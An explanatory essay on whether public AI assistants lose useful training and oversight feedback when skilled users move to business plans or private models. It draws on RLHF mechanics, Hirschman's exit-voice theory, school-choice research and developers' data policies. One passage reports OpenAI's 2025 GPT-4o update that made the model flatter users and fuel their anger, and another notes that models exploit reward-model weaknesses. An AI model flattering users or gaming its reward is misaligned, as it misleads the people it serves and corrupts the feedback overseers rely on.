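# Do public AI models lose useful feedback when their most skilled users leave?

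## What is the worry, and what would have to be true for it to be right?

Companies that build AI assistants use what users do and say to help train and check them. The worry is that the users best able to recognise a bad answer are leaving the assistants anyone can sign up for, and moving to business contracts, models they run on their own machines, and models that developers offer only to approved organisations. If so, the public versions lose these users' feedback, and may end up behaving worse or having more unreported faults.

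The default product is the version of an assistant that a person gets by signing up under consumer terms, whether free or paid. A skilled user is someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one in some field and say why. A nurse who catches a wrong dose is a skilled user, even on a free account.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that an organisation can decay faster when its most demanding customers have somewhere better to go. The worry about AI borrows from this argument, which is best known for its application to public schools. Whether the argument applies to AI depends first on what a company does with its users' judgments.

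### From a judgment to a changed model

After its first round of training, on a vast body of text, a language model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, an untuned model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline in an Internet gambling law. Developers first train such a model to imitate good answers, then adjust its behaviour using judgments of its answers by people or other models. This second step is called feedback-based alignment, and its classic version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

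*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many chatbots. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions change and that the answer is worth checking. The person preferred the second answer. Someone who did not follow South African politics might have picked either one, or chosen whichever sounded more careful.

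The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict choices like this. It gives each answer a score r, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to pick either. If A's score is one point higher, the rater picks A about 73 per cent of the time, and if it is two points higher, about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding ten to all of them changes no prediction.

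In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting point because, as Liu and colleagues explain, a model that optimises too hard against an imperfect reward model exploits the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving.

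The formula gives a rough estimate of how much a rater's skill matters. Label accuracy is the probability that a rater picks the better answer when one really is better. At 90 per cent accuracy, the fitted gap between the two scores is ln 9, about 2.2. At 60 per cent, where most raters are close to guessing, it is ln 1.5, about 0.4. If the penalty has a weight of one, ideal training multiplies the odds of the better answer by 9 in the first case and by only 1.5 in the second. The developer can compensate by lowering the penalty, but that also amplifies every other quirk of the reward model. Uninformed raters therefore mostly weaken the training signal, and they reverse it only when they share a mistake, such as a taste for flattery.

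But users are only one source of these judgments. In the classic recipe, hired annotators make the comparisons. Lambert also treats RLHF as one of a wider set of methods that now includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the answer. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and tastes that are hard to quantify. If that is right, losing skilled users should matter least for mathematics and code that a program can check, and more for something like medical advice, where someone with medical knowledge has to judge the answer.

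### Training on feedback, and finding faults with it

User feedback can provide a training signal, which is the information that changes a model through training, and an oversight signal, which is the information that lets people discover a fault, whether or not anyone trains on it. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes user feedback as a way to both improve and monitor AI systems, and points out that audits are too slow and expensive to run continuously.

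The two can conflict, as they did within a few days at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Before launch, some of its in-house expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI sided with the users. After launch, the company monitored usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and it began a full rollback the next day.

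So user feedback was a poor training signal here, but it was useful for oversight. The episode gives the worry some support, because experts had sensed a problem that didn't show up in the ratings. But those experts were OpenAI employees, and the company gave their judgment too little weight. No customer's departure caused the failure. OpenAI has not said whether the users whose feedback helped expose the problem were especially skilled.

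Training averages over many judgments, so the mix of raters matters a great deal, whereas finding a fault may take only one good report. Suppose 100 experts in a narrow field use a product, and each has a 1 per cent chance of noticing and reporting a particular fault. The chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent. If 60 of them leave, it drops to 33 per cent. If there were 10,000 experts and the same share left, the chance would stay near 100 per cent. This calculation optimistically assumes that the experts act independently and that somebody reads the reports. Still, it suggests that losing experts should weaken oversight in obscure fields well before it does in popular ones.

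### The railway that got worse

Hirschman's 1970 book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, grew out of a puzzle about the Nigerian railways. They became less efficient after trucks began competing with them for freight, when competition should have pushed them to improve. Labaree explains in *The Problem of Public Schools in a Liberal Democracy* that the most demanding shippers switched to trucks, so the railways no longer heard their complaints. Because the railways were a government agency, their managers kept the same budget while having less work to do.

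In Hirschman's terms, exit is leaving a product or organisation out of dissatisfaction or for a better option. Voice is complaining to the people who run it or pressing them for change. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives managers time to recover and members a reason to speak up. In the dictionary entry *Exit and Voice*, Hirschman (2018) calls exit powerful but blunt. Managers learn from it that something is wrong, but not what. Voice provides the detail, but it takes effort, and since everyone benefits from the result, each person is tempted to leave the complaining to others.

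The part of Hirschman's argument that matters most for AI is about which customers leave first. When a firm raises its price, the first to leave are those who barely thought the product worth buying. When quality falls, Hirschman argued, the first to leave can be the people who care most about quality. They notice the decline first and mind it most, and they switch to a better product if one exists, even a more expensive one. They are also the people who would have complained most effectively.

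Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously*, a study of how political scientists have used the theory, places this decay in cases where some people can leave and the rest cannot. When everyone can leave easily, managers have to respond to departures, and when nobody can leave, people organise and fight.

Brian Barry objected to Hirschman's theory in 1974, as Schoppa recounts, because leaving and complaining are separate decisions. A person can complain on the way out, or stay and say nothing. Scholars also disagree about whether an easy exit weakens voice at all. Some formal models imply that managers listen only to people who could leave. Hirschman accepted that the threat of exit can strengthen a complaint, and *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026) gives boycotts as a case where exit and voice strengthen each other. A skilled user who might leave could therefore be worth more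 to the public than one who cannot, and the damage comes from users who leave without complaining.

AI companies fit this picture very well in one respect. Hirschman (1980), an article revisiting the book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, added that voice matters most when producers, too, don't know what good service looks like. Its example was day care for small children, which people wanted before anyone knew how to do it well. Developers of AI assistants are in much the same position, and OpenAI calls choosing the right reward signals a difficult question. The article also describes unhappy customers circulating among equally poor suppliers, so that each firm gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones and learns nothing from the turnover.

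Revenue works differently here than it did for the railway. When a user moves from a consumer plan to a business contract with the same developer, the developer loses a user of its default product but may well earn more than before, so it sees no drop in revenue to warn it of the loss. That customer may also complain more. Hirschman observed that a firm that has spent time and money teaching a supplier its needs finds switching expensive, so it tends to complain rather than leave. It is unclear whether those complaints ever improve the public model.

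### Five premises

Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Skilled users leave default products, and do so at a higher rate than other users.
2. Leaving removes their feedback from what the developer can use for the public model.
3. Their feedback tells developers more than other people's does.
4. Nothing else replaces it: not hired experts, automated tests, other models' judgments, business customers or outside researchers.
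5. The public model therefore becomes worse, or less well checked, than it would otherwise have been.

The worry is that public models end up worse than they would have been if their most skilled users had stayed. It could be right even if public models improve every year, as long as they would have improved faster with those users' feedback. Equally, a bad public model doesn't prove that losing those users made it bad.

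The premises can also hold for only one of the two signals. Business contracts usually bar the developer from training on customer data by default, which cuts off much of the training signal, but they do not stop a customer from phoning the developer about a fault. Someone may also use a business account at work and a consumer account at home, in which case the developer loses only part of their feedback.

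There may also have been little feedback to lose. Frik and colleagues examined 32 AI products that asked users for feedback and found that the feedback tools were hard to discover, used unclear terms and were designed with little attention to what users got out of answering. If users can only give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, an expert's thumbs-down contains one bit of information, just like a beginner's. It is more likely to be right, but the expert's main advantage is being able to say why, and a thumbs-down doesn't let them do that.

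Speaking up also doesn't guarantee a result. In *Effective Voice*, Frey and Schneider (2020) distinguish voice that only expresses a view from voice that binds an institution through a known process, as a vote does. Chatbot ratings only express a view, since the developer decides whether to use them and how much they count. A developer could therefore ignore its skilled users even if they all stayed.

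The conclusion requires all of the first four premises to be true, so moderate doubts about each add up. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be about 41 per cent.

### Rich, expert, articulate, influential

Accounts of exit tend to treat several kinds of people as one group. Labaree writes in one place that "advantaged consumers" leave and in another that the most demanding customers do. Frey and Schneider quote a phrase from Hirschman's book that combines the two, about a lazy monopolist's "most fastidious and well-to-do customers". The two groups may overlap among parents choosing private schools or shippers paying for trucks, but we need evidence that they overlap among AI users.

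Each group matters to the argument for a different reason. People with money, or with an employer who has it, can leave easily. Experts judge answers accurately, but only in their own field. A lawyer who spots a bad contract clause may be a complete beginner about drug interactions. Articulate people can turn a correct judgment into a report that an engineer can act on. Influential people can get that report read, even after they leave, because a well-known critic can post a screenshot of a public chatbot's mistake without being a regular user. Business contracts complicate this further, because an employer that buys accounts for its whole staff moves skilled and unskilled users together, perhaps without any of them choosing to go.

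Even when experts in a small field keep using a public model, averaging can also hide their feedback. PRISM, the source of the South African example, gathered ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and Frik and colleagues cite its finding that average scores hid the preferences of minority groups. Specialists are a minority too, so averages could also hide their preferences.

The effect on feedback depends on how many of the users who leave are skilled. In an invented example, a model has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are skilled, and 200 users leave. If skill has nothing to do with who leaves, about 20 of the leavers are skilled, and skilled users still make up 10 per cent of those who remain. If 60 of the leavers are skilled, the share falls to 5 per cent. If the leavers are better paid but judge answers no better than anyone else, the developer loses a fifth of its feedback, and the rest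 is as accurate as before.

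## Did exit weaken voice in public schools?

The school version of the argument began as Hirschman's reply to Milton Friedman, the economist who in 1955 made the case for school vouchers, which give families public money to spend at private schools. Friedman expected schools to improve if they had to compete for pupils, and he saw taking a child out of a bad school as the direct way to express a low opinion of it. Hirschman complained that Friedman dismissed the alternative of arguing for change from inside as "cumbrous political channels" (quoted in McIlwain, Reckhow and Gordon, 2025, *School Choice and Household Participation in School District Politics*).

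Hirschman thought the channels parents use to influence public schools were worth keeping. Magness's *School Vouchers and the Inverse-Hirschman Scenario* lists what the parents who care most about quality do for a school: they join the parent–teacher association, vote in school-board elections, call the principal and warn other parents when standards slip. If a school is getting worse and vouchers are available, these parents leave first. The school then declines faster because it has lost the people who, in Hirschman's words, "might otherwise have fought deterioration".

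This reply makes two claims, that parents speak up less when they can easily leave and that the children who remain get a worse education. The first could be true and the second false, for instance if schools lose their best critics but work harder to avoid losing more pupils.

### Do parents speak up less?

Researchers in Sweden tested the first claim by counting complaints. Sweden uses vouchers to pay for pupils to attend independent schools, which opened in some municipalities but not others. *Competition and Voice in Public Education* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2026) compared changes in complaints between municipalities that gained competing schools and those that didn't, and found that complaints fell where competing schools opened.

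Sebhatu and colleagues found that neither fewer problems nor changes in the teaching staff explained the fall in complaints, and concluded that parents were leaving instead of complaining. The data were nationwide records from 1999 to 2011, according to *School competition and working environments*, a summary of the project from the Stockholm School of Economics. The result is close to what people worry will happen with public AI models, because the faults were still there and fewer people reported them. But a count of complaints doesn't show whether the missing ones would have been especially useful.

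American evidence suggests that exit weakens some kinds of voice more than others. In a nationally representative sample of parents and students, families with more schools of a given type to choose from were more likely to use that type. Where families had more options, parents did less to influence how the whole school was run, but they were no less likely to speak up about their own child's education.

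School-board elections are one way parents can influence the whole system. *Government Privatization and Political Participation* (Cook, Kogan and colleagues, 2019) examines these elections in Ohio, where charter schools grew from under 10,000 pupils in 1999 to over 100,000 in 2011. Charter schools are publicly funded but run independently of the local school district, so the elected board has no control over them. The study uses election results from 265 districts and compares districts within the same local economy as their charter enrolment changed.

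When the share of a district's pupils in charter schools rose by one percentage point, votes in school board elections fell by roughly 2.5 to 4 per cent. In an average-sized district, that means about 40 pupils moving and 100 to 160 fewer votes for each open seat. The estimate stays about the same size when the model allows each district its own trend over time, but it becomes too imprecise to rule out chance.

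Cook and colleagues calculate that even if each of the 40 pupils had two parents who would otherwise have voted, about 20 of the 100 missing voters would be unaccounted for. They suggest, but couldn't test, three explanations. The parents who left may have been the ones who would have got their neighbours to vote, teachers who lost their jobs may have been doing the same, or the arrival of charter schools may have drawn attention to how bad the district schools were and put people off voting. If the first explanation is right, a school district can also lose voice from people who stay.

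Two other results suggest that people did not vote because they had less at stake. Much of the drop disappeared when a school tax was on the ballot, since a tax affects residents wherever their children go to school. The drop also came mainly from people who had not voted in the previous local election, which fits the idea that voting is a habit.

It is less clear whether the lost votes changed anything. Cook and colleagues found little evidence that charter growth affected whether sitting board members won re-election or how often boards changed hands, although some of these estimates were imprecise. The study measured only the effect of each autumn's enrolment on elections a few months later, so it would have missed damage that built up slowly. School-board elections may also be a weak form of voice. Kogan, Lavertu and Peskowitz (2025) found in *High Turnover With Low Accountability* that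 nearly half of the races they studied had only enough candidates to fill the seats, and that board members who ran again won more than 80 per cent of the time.

The Ohio figures cover whole districts, so they can't show who stopped voting. McIlwain and colleagues came closer to showing this by matching Michigan pupils to registered voters at the same address. They studied about 150 districts that held votes in 2017 or 2019 on school bonds, which pay for buildings and repairs through a property tax. Average turnout was 24 per cent in households whose children all attended local district schools and 8 per cent in households that used charter schools or another district's schools.

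Part of that gap reflects differences in income, race and family size. After adjusting for these, turnout was still 12 percentage points lower for charter families and 15 points lower for families using another district's schools. The gap was only 2 points in the 2018 midterm elections, so these were not simply people who never vote.

But families who leave may have cared less about their local schools to begin with. McIlwain and colleagues checked this in eight districts that held two bond votes, comparing families who moved their children out between the votes with families who stayed. Only 145 households had left. The change in their turnout was about 2 points less favourable than the change among families who stayed, a difference that could easily be chance. So the Michigan study is good evidence that families who have left vote less on local school matters, but weak evidence that leaving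 is the reason.

Parents may also stop trying to improve a school while their children still attend it. *Disloyalty Is the Norm* (2024), a newsletter from the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado, describes interviews that Bryan Mann and Annah Rogers conducted with nine white families in gentrifying parts of Washington, D.C. The city allocates school places by lottery, and some families entered every year in case a better place came up, even when their child had no need to move. Mann and Rogers concluded that "choice undermines voice", because even the most committed parents kept entering the lottery instead of campaigning for their neighbourhood schools. Nine families in one city are too few to show how common this is, and the study had no comparison group without a lottery.

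Hirschman's argument is about how much voice remains in the school that parents leave. Supporters of school choice argue that choice strengthens voice. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, holds that choosing a school makes parents more involved in their children's education, and Cook and colleagues cite survey evidence that parents in voucher programmes become better informed and more politically active. This may well be true, but a parent who joins a new school's committee isn't helping the old school.

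### What happened to the children who stayed?

Pupils in Florida's public schools did slightly better as a private-school scholarship programme grew, according to *Effects of Maturing Private School Choice Programs on Public School Students* (Figlio, Hart and Karbownik, 2023). The programme gives companies tax credits for funding scholarships for low-income pupils. It grew from 15,585 pupils in 2002–03 to 108,098 in 2017–18, equal to nearly 4 per cent of the state's public-school enrolment.

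Before the programme began, some public schools had many private schools nearby and others had few. Those with many could lose more students as the programme grew. Figlio and colleagues followed about 1.2 million children and compared each child's results across years to see whether children improved more at the schools facing more competition.

Figlio and colleagues estimate that doubling the scholarship programme raised combined maths and reading scores by 5.1 per cent of a standard deviation more in high-competition areas than in low-competition ones. That would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. (Their model uses the logarithm of enrolment, so an exact doubling comes to about 3.5 per cent, since 5.11 × ln 2 ≈ 3.5.) Suspensions and absences also fell. Poorer pupils gained most, but better-off pupils, who were unlikely to qualify for a scholarship, gained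 a little too.

These effects are small, but in the opposite direction from the one Hirschman feared. Figlio and colleagues report that most earlier American studies of new voucher programmes also found small gains for pupils in public schools.

Figlio and colleagues tested whether the gain could have come from harder-to-teach pupils leaving. They used birth records, including the mother's education and the baby's weight, to predict how well each school's pupils would do. The predictions barely changed as the programme grew. Classes got slightly smaller, but not by enough to explain much of the gain. Figlio and colleagues conclude that the most plausible explanation is competition, meaning that schools did more to keep their pupils.

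Birth records don't show how demanding a parent is, though. Two mothers with the same education and income can differ widely in how often they call the principal. Florida's public schools may have lost their most demanding parents, and those parents' complaints, and still improved. Figlio and colleagues measured children's results, not parents' voice, so their study is evidence against Hirschman's second claim but provides little evidence about the first.

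As the programme grew, schools facing more competition became more likely to earn an A from the state, but also more likely to earn a D or an F. These grades partly reflect which pupils attend a school, so low grades don't prove that teaching got worse. But they are consistent with a narrower version of Hirschman's fear, in which many schools respond well to competition while a few lose their best advocates and decline. That pattern would not show up in an average gain of a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

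Figlio and colleagues compared areas with more and less competition, so they could not detect an effect that was the same everywhere. They point out that their estimate is too low if the programme helped all public schools. By the same logic, if the programme drained money or energy from all of them equally, the estimate would not show it.

Florida was also a fairly weak test of Hirschman's argument. The scholarships were for low-income families, so they gave well-off parents no new way to leave schools they were unhappy with. Private schools in Florida also generally can't choose among applicants. The results may not carry over to a programme that offers vouchers to every family and lets private schools choose their pupils, because it could remove far more of the active parents at once.

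Chile's voucher system allowed private schools to select pupils during the period Hsieh and Urquiola examined in their 2006 study. But as Figlio and colleagues explain, that study measured the combined effect on public and private school pupils. It is therefore a poor guide to how the children who stayed in public schools fared.

In Sweden, where complaints fell, researchers disagree about what happened to learning. Böhlmark and Lindahl (2012) found that the growth of independent schools improved results, mostly through effects such as competition rather than significantly larger gains for independent-school pupils. If so, pupils in public schools shared the benefit. *Competition and School Performance* (2018) used records of more than two million pupils who left school between 1991 and 2012 to dispute a similar finding based on municipal data. Over roughly that period, the share of ninth-graders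 at independent schools rose from 2.8 to 14.2 per cent. The Swedish evidence supports the claim that exit replaces voice, but it doesn't settle whether anyone learned less as a result.

Charter schools have had mixed effects on the districts they compete with. Cook and colleagues cite research finding that charter competition raised maths and reading scores in district schools, apparently because districts moved money from support services into teaching. They also cite evidence that the competition strained districts' finances.

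Lost votes could still do harm over a longer period. McIlwain and colleagues cite research showing that money from school bonds raises test scores and graduation rates, and only about 55 per cent of Michigan's bond proposals pass. In a close vote, the absence of a few supporters could defeat a proposal. But parents whose children go to school elsewhere have a reason to vote against the bond tax, so the local schools might be better off when some of them don't vote.

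### Can the option to leave make complaints stronger?

A school is more likely to take a complaint seriously if the parent can move the child, and the money that comes with the child, to another school. Wilson (2008) examines when this should happen in *Exit, Voice and Quality in the English Education Sector*, a theoretical paper without new data. Because English schools receive money according to how many pupils they have, Wilson argues that losing vocal parents need not do much damage, since their departure gives the school a reason to improve.

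Whether other families benefit depends on whether they want the same things as the parents who complain or leave. If everyone wants better teaching, a parent who demands it and gets it helps every child in the class. But parents also choose schools for their ethos, their location and the kinds of families who go there. When parents disagree about what would make a school better, the school can please some of them by making things worse for others.

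Wilson thought English schools had a particular reason to listen to middle-class parents. The headline figures in the national league tables were raw exam results, so a school could improve its ranking by attracting children who would have done well anywhere. Those children tend to have middle-class parents, who are also the most likely to complain and the most able to leave. Exit and voice reinforce each other for these parents, but other parents might gain nothing.

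AI products have the same problem. A pharmacist who gets a developer to correct a wrong dose helps everyone who asks about that drug, but experienced programmers who persuade the developer to shorten answers may deprive beginners of explanations they needed. Other users are therefore worse off when skilled users leave only where both groups want the same thing.

Magness describes what he calls the inverse-Hirschman scenario, in which a public school would have been better off without its most vocal parents. By 1959, courts had ordered the schools of Charlottesville, Virginia, to admit Black pupils to white schools. The state legislature was considering tuition grants, an early form of voucher, which white parents could have used to move their children to all-white private schools.

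John S. Battle Jr., the school system's attorney and a committed segregationist, opposed the grants. He told a parent–teacher meeting that white families should stay, because every desk a white child left empty might go to a Black child. Full classrooms, limits on class size and carefully drawn school zones would let the schools obey the courts on paper while admitting very few Black pupils. Hirschman wanted demanding parents to stay because they had influence over the school. Battle wanted these parents to stay for the same reason, but they were using that influence to keep Black children out.

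Magness argues that if the segregationist parents had left, the public schools would have begun to integrate, but concedes that private segregation would have continued for years. The argument holds only if the public schools stayed open. Prince Edward County, in the same state, closed its public schools for five years to avoid integration. It subsidised a private school for white children and left Black children with no education.

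Even so, the example shows that Hirschman's argument relies on the assumption that the people who speak up most want changes that would be good for everyone. Outspoken users of a chatbot may want it to flatter them, or to drop a safeguard that protects other people. A developer might make better decisions after such users left. The worry about losing feedback applies only to users who recognise real faults, and they are not always the most outspoken.

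### How AI products differ from schools

The most important difference is whether schools lose money when families leave. Labaree (2000), in *No Exit*, argues that American public schools respond mainly to voice, but when they fail, their unhappiest families tend to leave and the schools keep their funding. Under Florida's scholarship programme, by contrast, districts lost state money when pupils left for private schools, which gave them a reason to improve even if they were hearing fewer complaints.

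An AI developer faces similar pressure when a user cancels a subscription and goes to a rival, but not when the user moves to the developer's own business plan. Florida's encouraging results are therefore least relevant to the second kind of move.

However, people who move to a business plan may still be using the public model. Better teaching at a private school doesn't help pupils at a public school, but a developer can use one model for both its business customers and the general public. Suppose a hospital with a business contract reports a dangerous answer. People with free accounts benefit too if the developer corrects the model itself, but not if it only changes the hospital's settings. The comparison with private schools works better for people who switch to another company's model, run a model on their own computers or get access to one that the public can't use.

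Schools are also small. If a dozen active parents leave a school with 300 families, nobody may be left to run the parent–teacher association. A chatbot with millions of users depends on so few people for useful feedback only in obscure subjects.

Much of the American evidence is also about votes and other collective efforts, which work only if enough people join in. Reporting a bad answer from a chatbot is more like talking to a teacher about one child, and in the national sample that kind of voice did not decline when families had more choice. Unlike that conversation, which may help only the one child, a single report can let a developer fix the same fault for everyone.

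Pupils also affect one another directly. When able or well-behaved children leave a school, their classmates may learn less even if the teaching stays the same. Chatbot users don't affect one another's answers in this way, so the departure of skilled users can harm those who remain only if the developer learns less or has less reason to fix problems.

Finally, people can leave an AI product only partly, as some Michigan families did with their local school districts when they had one child in a district school and another elsewhere. Turnout in bond elections was 8 percentage points lower among these families than among families who used only local schools. The gap was larger for families who had left entirely. People with separate work and home accounts may likewise report fewer faults in the public product but not stop reporting them.

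Labaree argues that parents who choose private schools can't fully escape public education, because they still have to live and work with everyone the public schools taught. He hopes this will persuade them to keep speaking up. Doctors who use a specialist medical model are in a similar position, since their patients may still ask a free chatbot for advice. The Ohio results suggest that a general interest in other people's welfare isn't always enough, because the fall in voting shrank most clearly when residents' own taxes were at stake. A doctor treating someone who has followed a chatbot's bad advice has a more immediate reason to report it, if the developer makes reporting easy.

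## Whose feedback reaches training, and whose is left out?

A doctor who notices bad advice in a chatbot's answer can press thumbs-down, type an explanation, ask for another answer or close the window. The developer may learn something from each of these, but the terms of the doctor's account limit how it can use them. On most individual plans, the developer can train on the whole conversation unless the doctor opts out. On a hospital's business plan, it usually can't, even if the model is the same.

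### How a user's reaction reaches a model

Developers have confirmed that some kinds of feedback, including ratings, change their models. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) report in *Constraining Participation* that OpenAI gathered examples of false answers through ChatGPT's feedback features, added other labelled comparisons, and trained reward models on both. As a result, GPT-4 gave false answers less often than GPT-3.5. OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

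ChatGPT has also asked users to compare answers. In 2023, users who regenerated an answer could mark the new one as better, worse or the same. By May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes showed two answers at once and asked which was better. The Bradley–Terry formula requires comparisons like these, so OpenAI probably trains reward models on them. But this is an inference from the format, since OpenAI tells users only that it may train on their feedback.

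Written reports are especially useful for oversight because they can explain what was wrong with an answer. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, trained staff review the feedback people submit about Gemini, and Google uses it to find problems and develop its models. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it held a competition for written reports of possible harms and gave the winners $500 in credits for its paid services.

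Developers can also learn from conversations that nobody has rated. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", unless they opt out. OpenAI doesn't explain there how this training works. Because an unrated conversation includes no explicit judgment of the answer, a person or another model may have to provide one.

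Google says its reviewers read some Gemini chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later answers. The judgment therefore comes from the reviewer rather than the user. A skilled user's chats are still valuable, because a specialist's question may expose a weakness that ordinary questions don't. But the reviewer has to know enough about the subject to notice it.

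Implicit feedback is what an AI developer infers from users' behaviour. GitHub collects training data from its programming assistant, Copilot, including the suggestions that users accept or modify. If a programmer accepts a suggestion and then corrects one line, GitHub can see both the mistake and the correction. The programmer doesn't have to rate anything or write a report, so implicit feedback could capture a lot of expertise from people too busy to give feedback deliberately.

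It is less clear how much chatbot developers rely on implicit feedback. A rephrased question or an abandoned chat may mean that an answer failed, and a developer that can train on chat logs could look for these signs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't say in their guidance on data use whether they do. The signs are also ambiguous, since people close a chat both when they give up and when they have the answer they need.

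Developers can also give different groups of users different versions of a model and compare their reactions. OpenAI's small trial of the GPT-4o update influenced its decision to launch. A trial like this can determine which version the public gets without training either version on the feedback. Rules against training on business data don't necessarily exclude business users from such trials, so these users might still have some influence.

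### What feedback forms encourage

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, recruiting them through social media, developer forums and a paid survey site. They sought people who had given feedback, and 84 per cent had used at least one of ChatGPT's own feedback features. Some 76 per cent had given a thumbs rating and 63 per cent had compared a regenerated answer with the original, but only 29 per cent had written any feedback.

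People who wrote feedback also did so less often than people who gave thumbs ratings. About 26 per cent of the writers gave feedback at least about half the times they used ChatGPT, compared with 53 per cent of the raters. Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that the design encourages quick, individual feedback about performance. By May 2024, ChatGPT had replaced the text box that followed a thumbs-down with a list of preset categories. A pharmacist can choose a category faster than she can write a sentence, but OpenAI can't learn from the category which dose was wrong.

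Users also couldn't change a rating after submitting it. A programmer who approved some code on Monday and found a bug in it on Thursday couldn't correct the rating. Users couldn't discuss an answer with each other through the feedback form either. If two tax lawyers disagreed about an answer, OpenAI would receive one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down, without the argument that might have shown who was right.

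People who wrote feedback mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use of ChatGPT or report a technical problem. Social and ethical concerns were the least common motive. Only 11 per cent had heard back from OpenAI, and a busy professional who gets no reply has little reason to write again. Nearly all of those who did hear back were satisfied with the response.

The survey also found that daily users were more likely than others to give thumbs ratings, and that people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write feedback. If these people leave, the amount of feedback could fall by a larger percentage than the number of users. But both associations were weak, at 0.17 and 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

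Familiarity with AI is also a poor measure of skill in other fields. More than three-quarters of respondents were confident they could evaluate systems like ChatGPT, but nobody checked whether their judgments were correct. Confidence was higher among younger people and those who often followed AI topics. Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that the respondents were early adopters who don't represent ChatGPT users in general.

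Developers miss some feedback even when users stay. About a third of respondents who hadn't used any of the feedback features said they didn't know the features existed, the most common reason given. If a skilled user who never noticed the thumbs-down button leaves, the developer loses no explicit feedback, though it could still lose that person's chats and implicit feedback.

### The rules for each plan

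Most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default, Barrett (2026) reported in September in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*. Carter's *Is ChatGPT Safe?* (2026) found this was still true of ChatGPT's personal plans on 6 December. Paying more doesn't change the default, which is the same for ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Google's privacy notice for Gemini likewise covers people who pay for a personal plan.

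In 2025, Anthropic began asking individual users of its assistant Claude whether it could train on their chats. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to decide, after which they had to choose before they could keep using Claude (Anthropic, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). Several news reports give an earlier date, probably because Anthropic first planned to introduce the new policy on 28 September and then moved it to 8 October (Anthropic, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*). Anthropic revised the policy again in January and July 2026, but individuals can still control whether it trains on their conversations.

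Anthropic describes training on users' data as the user's choice. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Claude · Claude.ai Terms of Service*, a summary by a site that tracks companies' terms, describes it as the default, with an option to turn it off. The difference matters for people who accept new terms without reading them.

GitHub made a similar change the following spring. On 3 March 2026 it still said that it didn't train on data from any Copilot plan, according to the IT company Classmethod (2026). Since 24 April it has trained on data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opt out. A programmer who moves from Copilot Pro to Copilot Business now takes training data away from GitHub, which wasn't the case when GitHub trained on neither plan. Even so, GitHub can learn from many skilled individuals whose data it didn't train on before.

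The four developers differ most in how they treat ratings from business users. Anthropic, for example, doesn't train on the chats of a law firm with a Claude Team plan by default. But Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that if a lawyer at the firm gives a thumbs-down to a badly drafted contract clause, Anthropic can store the entire conversation for up to five years and train on it. The firm can prevent this by turning off ratings for all its staff.

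If the firm used Gemini through Google Workspace, Google's package of office software, Google would use the rating to look for trends, fix bugs and improve safety features, but not to train the models behind the service. In Gmail or Docs, the lawyer could also describe the problem and choose to share the question and answer. Google's list of what users can send from the standalone Gemini app includes only the thumbs rating, so a developer looking for faults would have much less information.

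One way business customers can share data with OpenAI for training is by giving feedback in the Playground, a page where software developers can try out its models. OpenAI doesn't explain whether a thumbs rating inside ChatGPT Business or Enterprise also shares data for training. It promises in *Managing data sharing and privacy in ChatGPT Business* not to train on a workspace's data, which suggests that such ratings don't reach training. GitHub counts ratings as interaction data, which it excludes from training for business accounts, so ratings from those accounts should be excluded too.

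| Plan | Training on conversations | How long the developer keeps data | What a rating does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | Deleted chats disappear within 30 days, with legal and safety exceptions | Allows training on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu | Not by default | Enterprise and Edu customers decide | Unclear |
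| Anthropic: Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes, if the user allows it | Five years with training allowed, 30 days without | Allows training on the whole conversation, kept for up to five years |
| Anthropic: Claude Team and Enterprise | Not by default | Up to five years for rated conversations | Allows training on the whole conversation, unless the customer turns ratings off |
| GitHub: Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Yes, unless the user opts out | Up to five years, often less | Becomes part of the training data, unless the user opts out |
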